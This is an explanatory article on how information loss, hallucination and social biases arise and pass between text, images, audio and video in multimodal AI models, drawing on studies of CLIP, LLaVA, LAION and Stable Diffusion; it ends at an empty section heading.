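# How errors and biases pass between text, images, audio and video in multimodal AI models

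## How does a multimodal system turn images, sound and text into one answer?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Chat assistants use these models to answer questions about a photograph, describe a video clip or hold a spoken conversation. Most multimodal models are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

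A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so photographs and recordings have to become vectors too. A network called an encoder converts the raw input, such as pixels or a waveform, into embeddings, which are vectors that each represent an input or part of one. This conversion loses some information, which can cause errors in another modality. If a picture's embeddings lack a detail, the model may use a wrong word when it describes the picture. The error can then pass to the next model that learns from pictures if its training data includes that description as a caption.

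### Four designs

In a shared embedding space, matching items from different modalities lie close together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard example, CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together while pushing mismatched ones apart. To classify a photograph, a user embeds a few candidate descriptions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one whose vector lies closest to the photograph's. CLIP outputs similarity scores rather than sentences, representing each picture as a single vector to compute them.

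To build a system that answers in sentences, developers attach an encoder to a language model through a connector, a module that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can process. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, using CLIP's image encoder and the language model Vicuna. Alibaba's Qwen-VL models use the same design, and its Qwen-Omni models add an encoder for sound. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one variant, Fuyu-8B, which has no pre-trained image encoder and feeds patches of raw pixels to the language model through a simple projection.

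A cascade is a chain of separate models in which each model after the first receives only the previous one's output. A familiar example is a voice assistant in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a language model answers it. The language model receives the user's words, but it misses a sarcastic tone or a smoke alarm in the background unless the recogniser includes it in the transcript.

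Cascades are also used to train models that have a different design. To produce practice conversations for LLaVA, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and object coordinates of each picture, but not the picture itself, and had it write questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture. They collected 158,000 samples this way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for sound, in which the audio encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text from a speech recogniser.

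Unified models both read and generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) groups them by how they generate images. Chameleon and Emu3 convert images into tokens and predict image tokens one after another. Transfusion and BAGEL process text and images in one network but generate images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Qwen-Image passes the internal vectors of a vision-language model to a separate diffusion network. *InfoTok* (2026) describes a tension between the semantic abstraction that helps a model understand images and the appearance details it needs to generate them. For example, an encoding that is sufficient to identify an animal may well omit the markings needed to redraw it faithfully.

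### One photograph and one question

Among the pictures that Liu and colleagues collected for LLaVA is one of an open refrigerator, with a box of strawberries, some blueberries and several pots of yogurt. One of the questions that go with it asks whether there is strawberry-flavoured yogurt in the fridge. In the connector design the answer comes out of this chain:

answer = LM(connector(encoder(image)), text)

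*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes out the same chain and defines every function in it. The chain is easiest to follow starting from the innermost function.

The encoder receives only the image, not the question. It divides the photograph into a grid of small patches and outputs one vector per patch. In the LLaVA version that Li and colleagues studied, it outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. One vector may mainly represent the corner of the strawberry box and another may mainly represent part of a yogurt lid, but each also includes some information from its surroundings. The encoder produces the same 576 vectors whether the user asks about flavours or the colour of the shelf, so it cannot preserve the small print on a lid specifically for a question that depends on it.

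The connector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for word vectors. LLaVA's connector outputs one vector per patch, while others output fewer. The sizes below, from Li and colleagues, are the number of vectors times the length of each.

| Model | After the encoder | After the connector | What the connector does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | converts each patch separately |
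| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | merges every four neighbouring patches |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors |

The sizes alone do not settle how much useful detail disappears at this step, which Li and colleagues went on to measure.

Meanwhile, the system turns the question into vectors, one per token, and joins them end to end with the image vectors. The language model (LM in the formula) receives a single sequence in which image and text vectors have the same format. Fusion, the point at which the system combines evidence from several modalities, happens inside the language model in this design, where attention layers let each position in the sequence draw on the positions before it. The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model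 again, so each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on the conversations GPT-4 had written. The encoder stayed fixed in both stages, so LLaVA kept CLIP's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

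Sound and video go through the same steps. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the audio encoder outputs one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound, and the system processes only a sample of each video's frames. The vectors for sound, frames and text then go into one sequence, with time stamps to keep sound and picture aligned. A part of the model called the Thinker writes text, and another called the Talker turns the result into speech.

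### What a later stage cannot restore

Information theory puts a limit on every chain of this sort. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how far knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Let X be a fact about the scene, Y the encoder's output and Z the connector's output. The connector computes Z from Y alone, so X can affect Z only through Y. Mathematicians write this as a chain, X→Y→Z, and for any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

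I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Venkataramanan (2015) states the inequality in *Channel Coding Converse* as "Processing the data Y cannot increase the information about X". Tulsiani (2025) proves it in a few lines in *Information and Coding Theory*. Someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so H(X|Y) equals H(X|Y,Z). Removing Y cannot reduce the uncertainty about X, so H(X|Y,Z) is at most H(X|Z). Subtracting each from H(X) gives the inequality.

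Suppose that a yogurt pot is equally likely to be any of four brands, so identifying the brand takes two bits of information. The encoder's vectors identify the brand, but the connector loses one bit, and its output only narrows the choice to two brands. A language model of any size can then name the right brand at most half the time, though it can still give an answer. Suppose instead that one of the two remaining brands outsells the other nine to one. A model whose training data reflected those sales will name the popular brand and be right about nine times in ten. It will word its answer as it would if the label were legible, so users cannot tell from the wording which answers are wrong.

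Compression can preserve all the relevant information. The two sides of the inequality are equal when Z keeps everything in Y that bears on X, and statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In Tulsiani's example, a coin has one of two known biases, and the number of heads reveals as much about which bias it has as the full sequence of tosses. Whether a stage loses anything relevant depends on the question. An accurate caption, "two dogs on a beach", is as good as the photograph for counting the dogs, but it doesn't show which of them wears a collar.

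The limit also applies only where the later stage has no other source of information about X, as in a cascade that passes on a single transcript. In the connector design, the user's text arrives separately and may add information ("what does the blue pot say?" reveals that there is a blue pot). In a video, the soundtrack can supply what the frames lack. In these cases, the limit applies to all the sources combined.

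The inequality does not measure how easily the next stage can use the information it receives. LLaVA's original connector was a single matrix that turned 1,024 numbers into several thousand, and multiplication by such a matrix is usually reversible. When it is, the connector loses no information, but the language model may still fail to use what arrives.

### Where errors enter

An error can enter through the training data, the encoder, the connector, fusion or generation. Surveys group the causes slightly differently. Bai and colleagues use data, model, training and inference, while *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates perceptual, cross-modal and response modules and adds low-quality data as a cause. The five-part list used here separates the encoder from the connector, which matters when deciding which part to repair.

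Training data can bias a model towards answering yes. Bai and colleagues report that the conversations developers use for training seldom include questions whose correct answer is no, and that models tend to answer yes whatever the question. If a user shows a model a photograph of an empty sofa and asks whether the cat is on it, the model may say yes.

An encoder can lose fine detail. Suppose someone photographs a supermarket shelf and asks for the brand of the yogurt on the top row, where the letters are a few pixels high. The encoder's vectors may represent a pot with writing on it but not which letters. Liu and colleagues make the same point with their refrigerator example, where identifying a yogurt's brand requires a high-resolution image. A connector can also introduce errors, even when the encoder has kept the detail. If the encoder has kept every digit on an electricity meter and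 the connector then merges neighbouring patches, the digits may be preserved but their order lost, so the model gives a reading with two digits swapped.

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure of fusion with a street scene. The video shows a blue car and a woman walking a dog, but the only sound is a siren from an ambulance out of view. The model describes a car engine and a barking dog and leaves out the siren.

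Generating the answer adds more errors, because each new word depends on the words already written. A description of a desk may correctly mention a laptop and a mug, then add a pair of glasses, which are common on desks but absent from this one. *ReactBench* (2026) lists among the known causes of such additions that attention to the image is gradually diluted during long outputs.

It is hard to tell from a model's answer in which of these places an error arose. LLaVA answered yes to the question about strawberry yogurt, although the refrigerator held only yogurt and strawberries. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA at times treats an image as a "bag of patches", capturing its contents but not the relations among them. That is plausible, but a habit of answering yes would produce the same reply, as would a strong prior (what a model expects from its training before it looks at the input)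 that yogurt near strawberries is strawberry yogurt. The information about the lid may never have reached the vectors, may have reached them without affecting the answer, or may have been overridden by an expectation. A single "yes" doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

### Loss, bias, modality dominance and hallucination

Researchers describe such failures with four words that they often use loosely.

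A stage in the chain loses information when something about the input could be recovered before that stage but not after it. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that they use "information loss" more broadly, to include changes in how the vectors are positioned relative to one another. They acknowledge that such changes might be better described as a discrepancy than as true loss.

A bias is a tendency to err in one direction over many inputs. For example, a model that wrongly answers "yes" once has made an error, but it is biased if it wrongly answers "yes" more often than it wrongly answers "no". This can happen even when no information is lost and the model has all the evidence it needs.

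Modality dominance is a model's tendency to follow one modality when several disagree. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "modality bias" in *Tri-PvP*. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) use the same term more broadly in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, for an imbalance in which some modalities dominate learning and others are underused. A model can have this imbalance even when all its inputs agree. The paper expresses it as the dominant modality's contribution divided by the underused one's, but intends the ratio as an illustration, not for calculation.

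Even the narrow sense is easy to measure incorrectly. Piao and colleagues point out that a photograph of a dog is direct evidence, whereas the sentence "this is a dog" is a claim. A test in which the two conflict cannot show whether a model favors pictures over text or direct evidence over claims.

Hallucination is the most loosely defined of the four terms. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) says existing literature applies the word to any factually incorrect or nonsensical text a model generates. Bai and colleagues narrow it to text that does not match the picture, and they count missing objects as a mismatch. *COPO* (2025) likewise refers to "hallucinations with omission", which applies the term to what may be only loss. Piao and colleagues reserve the word for answers that match none of the conflicting inputs and do not mention the conflict, so they would not call it hallucination when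 a model follows the wrong modality. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the field has too many definitions and that a usable one must specify what counts as true, which part of it the model had access to, and what should happen when sources conflict.

For tracing errors, it is most useful to define a hallucination narrowly, as a claim in the output that the input does not support. This definition does not specify the cause. In the street scene, the barking is a cross-modal hallucination, a false report about one modality (sound) prompted by the content of another (the visible dog). The missing siren is an omission. It is also a loss if the siren can no longer be recovered from the vectors inside the model, but we cannot tell that from the description alone.

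## How does a bias in training data pass from words to pictures and back?

If most web captions containing the word "nurse" accompany photographs of women, a CLIP model trained on those pairs will place its vector for "nurse" nearer to pictures of women than to pictures of men. When a user shows it a man and a woman in plain clothes and asks which is the nurse, it will tend to pick the woman. In an image generator trained on the same pairs, the bias passes from words to pictures. The generator learns what sort of picture goes with a given text, so it will tend to draw a woman when asked for a nurse of unspecified gender.

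Captioning models carry the bias from pictures to words. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) described in *Women also Snowboard* how such models exaggerate biases in their training data because they rely too much on the surroundings when choosing between words like "man" and "woman". A model trained mostly on images of men snowboarding may write "man" even when a helmet and jacket hide the snowboarder's gender.

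*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of bias in data. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and some target share, such as half. Association bias is the difference between groups in how often a label, such as an occupation, occurs with each. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women has no representation bias against a target of half, but if all its engineers are men, it has a strong association bias.

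### The LAION-400M audit

Researchers long blamed the data for these biases but could not check, because nobody had labelled the people in a web-scale dataset. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs on which the OpenCLIP project trained several open versions of CLIP. Their copy held about 376 million pairs because some of the links no longer worked.

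An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. That left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three multimodal models then sorted a sample of 3 million boxes by perceived gender into female, male, mixed and unclear. The team trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, though two were enough for some of the "mixed" ones, and ran it over the whole dataset. They built a second classifier in much the same way for seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity.

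Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand. The gender classifier never confused men with women in these images, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". On race and ethnicity, the automatic labels agreed with the annotators' labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The automatic labels therefore record how a model classifies people's appearance, and inferring gender from clothing is itself a mild form of the bias being studied.

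Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. The imbalance is greater in images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, where the share of men is 57% above its baseline in the dataset. In these images, the share of people the classifier labelled Black is 51% above baseline, and the share labelled Middle Eastern is 206% above, or about triple the baseline.

To test whether such skews reach the models, Girrbach and colleagues restricted themselves to gender and measured it twice for each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The dataset measure is simple. They took every caption containing the word, kept those whose image showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. For CLIP they used similarity scores:

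d(c) = (mean similarity of c to images of women − mean similarity of c to images of men) / standard deviation

Here c is the category word, similarity is the cosine between its vector and an image's vector, and the standard deviation is taken over all the images. They also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per category, and calculated the share of women.

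They then fitted a straight line from the dataset measure to each model measure. For CLIP, the line accounted for 71% of the variation between categories on test images from LAION-400M itself, and for 57% and 64% on two other image sets. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it accounted for 64% and 63%. Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results as 60–70% of the gender bias. The fit was worse on a second list of 356 categories, probably because many of them are general adjectives that often appear in captions of pictures without people.

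The percentage, known as R², measures how well the counts predict which categories lean which way. It doesn't measure how far the model leans, so it isn't the portion of the bias that came from the data. For example, women might make up 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the training pictures for five jobs, while a generator draws women in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of cases. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 100%, even though the generator has exaggerated every skew in the data.

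Roughly a third of the variation remains unexplained. Fitting curves instead of straight lines explains only one to three percentage points more. Girrbach and colleagues suspect indirect associations, where a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear near it. They also mention the training procedure and amplification by the model as possible causes. For Stable Diffusion, a simpler possible explanation is that its developers trained it on subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B, and took its text encoder from CLIP, whose training data is not public. The same analysis for race and ethnicity was inconclusive, because too few captions combined the category words with people who were not white.

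### Do models amplify the bias they inherit?

Bias amplification is the generated share minus the training share, where both shares count the group that is already in the majority. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures with "welder" in the caption, 800 of men and 200 of women, and a generator draws men in 92% of its pictures for "a photo of a welder". Amplification is 92 − 80 = 12 percentage points. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use an equivalent formula in terms of the percentage of women among generated images (G) and training images (T):

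A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For the welders, this is |8 − 50| − |20 − 50| = 42 − 30 = 12. The two versions agree when the majority stays the same, and Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations where it changes.

Now suppose the caption writers tended to mention gender when it surprised them. They wrote "female welder" or similar for 136 of the 200 women and specified the gender of only 64 of the 800 men. The other 800 captions use just "welder", as the prompt does, and 64 of their pictures, or 8%, show women. The generator also drew women 8% of the time, so it did not amplify the bias relative to the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

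LAION's captions follow this habit. Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated gender explicitly, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. "President" in a caption may mean the president of a business association, whereas Stable Diffusion tends to draw a head of state. To see how much these differences mattered, Seshadri and colleagues generated images for 62 occupations with four short prompts and compared them with progressively closer subsets of the training data. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

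| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without explicit gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar and without explicit gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

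The last row somewhat understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the model only has to follow them. With captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. When those captions were also matched to the prompts, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", and nobody has explained the difference. Still, most of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between the prompts and the training captions, so a convention among caption writers has skewed the pictures. This matters for diagnosing the bias, but a user who asks for a welder still gets a man 92% of the time.

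*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) reports a more mixed result from 1.8 million LAION-5B images of about 150 occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 amplified the gender skew for 56% of the occupations, reproduced it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. The researchers selected training images by similarity to the prompt, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

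The settings of the generator matter too. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, took diffusion models that were already trained and changed only how they sampled pictures from them. One such setting is the guidance scale, w. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

guided prediction = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

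A larger guidance weight w pushes the picture towards what is typical of the prompt, including the stereotype. Roos and colleagues studied one dataset that pairs digits with background colours and another of faces in which most "young" people are women and most "old" people are men. On both, they found that the same trained model could be less biased than its data at low guidance and more biased at high guidance.

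The number of sampling steps had a similar effect. Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompted for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", gave the stereotypical gender in 94.9% to 98.7% of images, depending on the number of steps. The image quality score levelled off early while the bias kept rising. Random noise during sampling strengthened the bias, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more of the rare cases. They mostly varied one setting at a time and didn't estimate the gender split among lawyers in the training data, so the experiment shows a change in bias but doesn't establish that the model amplified the bias in its training data.

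The claim that a model amplifies bias is incomplete unless it specifies which captions, prompts and settings were compared. Many studies use the workforce as their baseline rather than the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics and found that they underrepresented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Women are 48% of scientists in those statistics but 1–18% in the pictures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in a profession and their share in the generated images, and found that the models exaggerated existing imbalances. Part of these gaps may already exist in the web's photographs before any training.

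### When two biased inputs meet

A model that reads a picture and a caption together may pick up bias from both. Drissi (2024), in *More is Less?*, proposes a way to classify the outcome by comparing the bias score of the combination with the scores of the text and the image. The biases amplify each other if the combined score is higher than both of the others, and mitigate each other if it is lower than both. A score in between counts as neutral, though the result can still be far more biased than the less biased input.

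Drissi applied the scheme to categories such as religions and nationalities and reports 22% amplification, 11% mitigation and 67% neutral. These percentages are very weak evidence about real models because Drissi simulated the scores by controlled random sampling and computed Sm as a weighted combination of St and Si plus noise. If the weights add up to one, the weighted combination lies between the two scores, so every case would be neutral without the noise. This would also explain the finding that amplification occurs when the text and image biases are comparable. With scores of 0.60 and 0.58, a little noise is enough to push Sm outside the range between them, whereas with 0.99 and 0.30 it would take a lot. The percentages also don't match the paper's results section, which lists four amplified categories, one mitigated and thirteen neutral, or 22%, 6% and 72%. The definitions could still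 be useful to someone with measured scores.

### Training on captions and pictures from other models

Models write a growing share of training captions. LLaVA's training conversations, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing the pictures, are an early example. If a captioning model calls every doctor "he", a model trained on those captions may learn to link pictures of doctors with that pronoun. *TextTeacher* (2026), which describes a method for using captions to help train vision models, warns that gender, racial or cultural biases in a captioning model's data could pass through its captions into visual features, where they would be hard to audit. This route is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

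The experiments that come closest to testing this had mixed results. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, gradually replaced the photographs in two captioned datasets with images generated by Stable Diffusion, then trained CLIP-style models and captioning models on the altered datasets. They expected a feedback loop, but bias didn't rise uniformly, and on some tasks it fell. They suggest several possible causes, including blurry faces in the generated images and biases already present in the original data.

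Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, retrained Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for ten rounds, always with the same human captions, which contained no gendered words. Across ten occupations, the share of women in the pictures rose, even where women were already the large majority. The pictures also became more saturated with each round, and this seems to have caused the shift, because most occupations moved back towards their original gender ratio when the team reduced the saturation after each round. Presumably the model associates vivid colours with women, so a drift in colour led to a gender bias.

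Hu and colleagues also let a captioner and a generator train on each other's output. Adding models to the loop could make the deterioration worse unless the added models stayed frozen after training on human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises this result as a loss of rare cases that spreads from either side and grows. However, the experiment used only 1,000 samples from one dataset. There is also little evidence on how much of a gender skew in captions a new model inherits, because none of these studies trains a new model on captions with a known skew and measures the effect.

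### Speech and video

Speech gives a model cues about the speaker that a transcript would omit. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio language models on 1,370 clips in which male and female speakers said the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", better described the speaker. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased of the eight, the log odds ratio for occupations was 0.63, so the odds of a stereotypically male term were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the model read the words as text under a typically male or female name, the log odds ratio was 0.23. Almost all the models showed more bias with voices than with names.

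A name and a voice may differ in how clearly they convey gender, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of modality. Three of the models had no significant bias, and the models that were poor at telling men's voices from women's had log odds ratios near zero. This fits the rule that a model can't act on information it doesn't have, but the models that recognised gender well were also generally larger and more capable. *VIBE* (2026) reports that open-ended answers shift with the speaker's accent. Its bias scores reached 27.44 for DeSTA and stayed below 10 for the seven other models. Gender skew also occurs from text to speech. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025), speech generators instructed to sound like someone in a given occupation produced gender-skewed voices for many occupations. None of these studies traces the bias to counts in the training data,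 as the LAION audit does for images.

The best-documented way for bias to reach video is through human preferences between images. Developers often tune a video generator with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between images to predict which output they would prefer. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias through this process. The human choices in two preference datasets strongly favoured White people and also showed a gender preference, and the reward models trained on them exaggerated both. The team then tuned a video generator with different reward models and gave it prompts for 42 activities, such as "a person is baking". Tuning shifted the generator's output towards whichever gender the reward model scored higher. It also made a character's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, so the stereotyped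 videos looked smoother and more convincing. Because the team changed the reward model and compared the videos before and after, this is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. The labels came from three vision-language models, which may have their own biases.

### Rebalancing the data

If skewed pairs cause the bias, balancing them should reduce it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this by training more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. Their algorithm weights each pair so that men and women appear equally often and gender is uncorrelated with occupation, then samples pairs according to those weights. It kept about 90% of the data.

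Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias. Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last in training, and balanced data in the final 10% had a large effect. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model on a small balanced set can therefore expect to correct a general bias towards men more easily than an association between men and engineering.

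Even after the data is balanced, CLIP may still connect pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines occur with men elsewhere in the data. When the team also removed correlations with such proxies, representation bias fell further but association bias got worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

Balancing initially improved image classification but hurt the retrieval of matching captions, because it removed pictures of people, which are common in retrieval tests. With better-filtered data and a newer architecture, SigLIP, balancing no longer hurt retrieval. Without task-specific training, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. To measure bias, the team showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation,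 the difference between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied photographs. Most of the bias remained, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough on its own.

Some of the remaining measured bias may come from the test pictures. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) describes synthetic test images that remove the usual correlations between gender and background. CLIP's measured bias was lower on these images than on natural photographs, which suggests that part of the reported gender bias is a response to backgrounds such as kitchens and sports fields. A version of CLIP without the vector components most correlated with gender had the lowest bias of the models tested, but its ImageNet accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 63.2%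 for the unmodified model.

Friedrich and colleagues correct the generator's output instead of changing the data. Their method, Fair Diffusion, adds a second instruction to the guidance during sampling, which pushes each picture towards a man or a woman at random. In their tests, this brought the shares of men and women close to half for occupations where Stable Diffusion's own pictures were far from balanced. Someone has to specify in advance which attribute to balance and for which prompts, and associations that nobody listed stay in the model.

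## What do shared image-text embeddings leave out?

The web captions that lead CLIP to associate nurses with women also shape which features of a picture it represents. If captions for photos of dogs on beaches seldom mention the dogs' collars, training on those captions does little to teach CLIP to encode collars in its image vectors.

The vector is much smaller than the picture. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes, one for each of three colours at every pixel. A vector of 512 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 2,048 bytes, less than a seventieth as much.

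However, comparing bytes overstates how much meaning is lost. In a patch of blue sky, each pixel is nearly the same as its neighbours, and many other bytes record sensor noise or exact shades that hardly anyone would ask about. Two photographs of a parked car, taken a second apart, may differ in most of their bytes and still show the same thing. The vector's 16,384 bits could in principle store the answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions about the picture, so its size alone doesn't explain what it leaves out.

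### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns from batches of image-caption pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the model does badly at matching the images in a batch to their captions. For a batch of N pairs, the contrastive loss, also known as InfoNCE, is:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here i and j each run from 1 to N, and aᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vector of image i and the vector of caption j, so aᵢᵢ is the similarity of a matching pair. The function exp(z) is e to the power z, and log is its inverse. The temperature τ (tau) is a positive number, and lowering it makes small differences in similarity matter more. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) report in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that CLIP's temperature starts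 at 0.07 and settles at 0.01 during training.

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of the N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i. Both depend only on differences between similarities. Adding the same constant to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change.

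Suppose a batch holds three captions, "a dog on a beach", "a plate of pasta" and "a city at night". The photograph of the dog has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the others. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of the right caption is 1/(1 + 2e⁻²⁰), which is about four billionths below 1. The image encoder can reach this probability by representing only the dog or only the beach. Representing the dog's collar as well would barely lower the loss.

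If the batch also includes the caption "two dogs on a beach", which has a similarity of 0.29 with the same photograph, the probability of the right caption drops to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and training now pushes the encoder to represent the number of dogs. The loss therefore favours encoding a detail only if captions mention it, or at least correlate with it, and it helps tell apart pairs in the same batch. Larger batches contain more captions that nearly match a given photograph, but a random batch of web captions will rarely contain two that differ only in who is chasing whom.

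### What captions fail to mention

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between a detailed picture and a sparse caption "information imbalance". They argue that it causes two known effects in CLIP-like models: a bias towards objects over attributes such as colour and size, and the modality gap, a separation between image vectors and text vectors in the shared space.

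They attribute the object bias to the image encoder receiving the picture without its caption. The encoder can't tell which attributes the caption will mention, so it does best by giving most weight to what captions nearly always mention, usually the main object, and less weight to the rest.

To test this, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the captions. Each image shows a handwritten digit that varies in five attributes: colour, size, stroke thickness, swelling and fractures. The digit plays the part of the object, and every caption includes it. The same picture can have a short caption like "yellow-9" or a full one that names all five attributes. They trained small CLIP models on versions of the dataset that differed only in the captions and measured how much the digit dominated the image vectors:

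object bias = ½ × (similarity gain from sharing an object − similarity gain from sharing an attribute)

The gain from sharing an object is the average similarity between images with the same object minus the average similarity between images with different objects. If sharing an object, such as a digit, raises the similarity by 0.9 and sharing an attribute raises it by 0.1, the bias is half the difference, or 0.4. Zero means no bias, and a negative value means a bias towards attributes.

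The table shows the results for four sets of captions and three vector lengths. The averages in the left column follow from the word frequencies that Schrodi and colleagues give.

| Attributes per caption, on average | Bias, 12 numbers per vector | Bias, 15 numbers | Bias, 18 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 2.7 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3.9 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
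| 5 (all) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Captions that named everything reduced the bias by about two thirds in the shortest vectors and by about a third in the longest. Some bias remained, so missing words don't explain all of it. In a similar experiment, every caption named the digit and between one and five attributes. The modality gap also shrank and accuracy rose as the captions named more attributes.

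The bias depends on how reliably captions mention a feature when the picture has it, rather than on how common the words are. In the first row of the table, every word is equally frequent across the dataset, yet the bias is at its largest. The captions of LAION-2B, a web collection of two billion image-text pairs, even mention attributes more often than objects. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed that reliability matters by training five models, each on captions that always named a different feature, such as colour or thickness. Each model became biased towards that feature.

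The same team measured 98 existing models and found that most were biased towards objects, but they found no clear link between the size of the bias and accuracy on attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes. One CLIP model picked the right object out of 245 for 44.7% of the pictures in a test set, but the right adjective out of 115 for only 18.7%. Part of that gap arises because the test accepts only one adjective per picture, even though a car can be both old and rusty. A low attribute score is therefore poor evidence of object bias, and reducing the bias won't necessarily improve the score.

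### Word order, similar-looking pictures and negation

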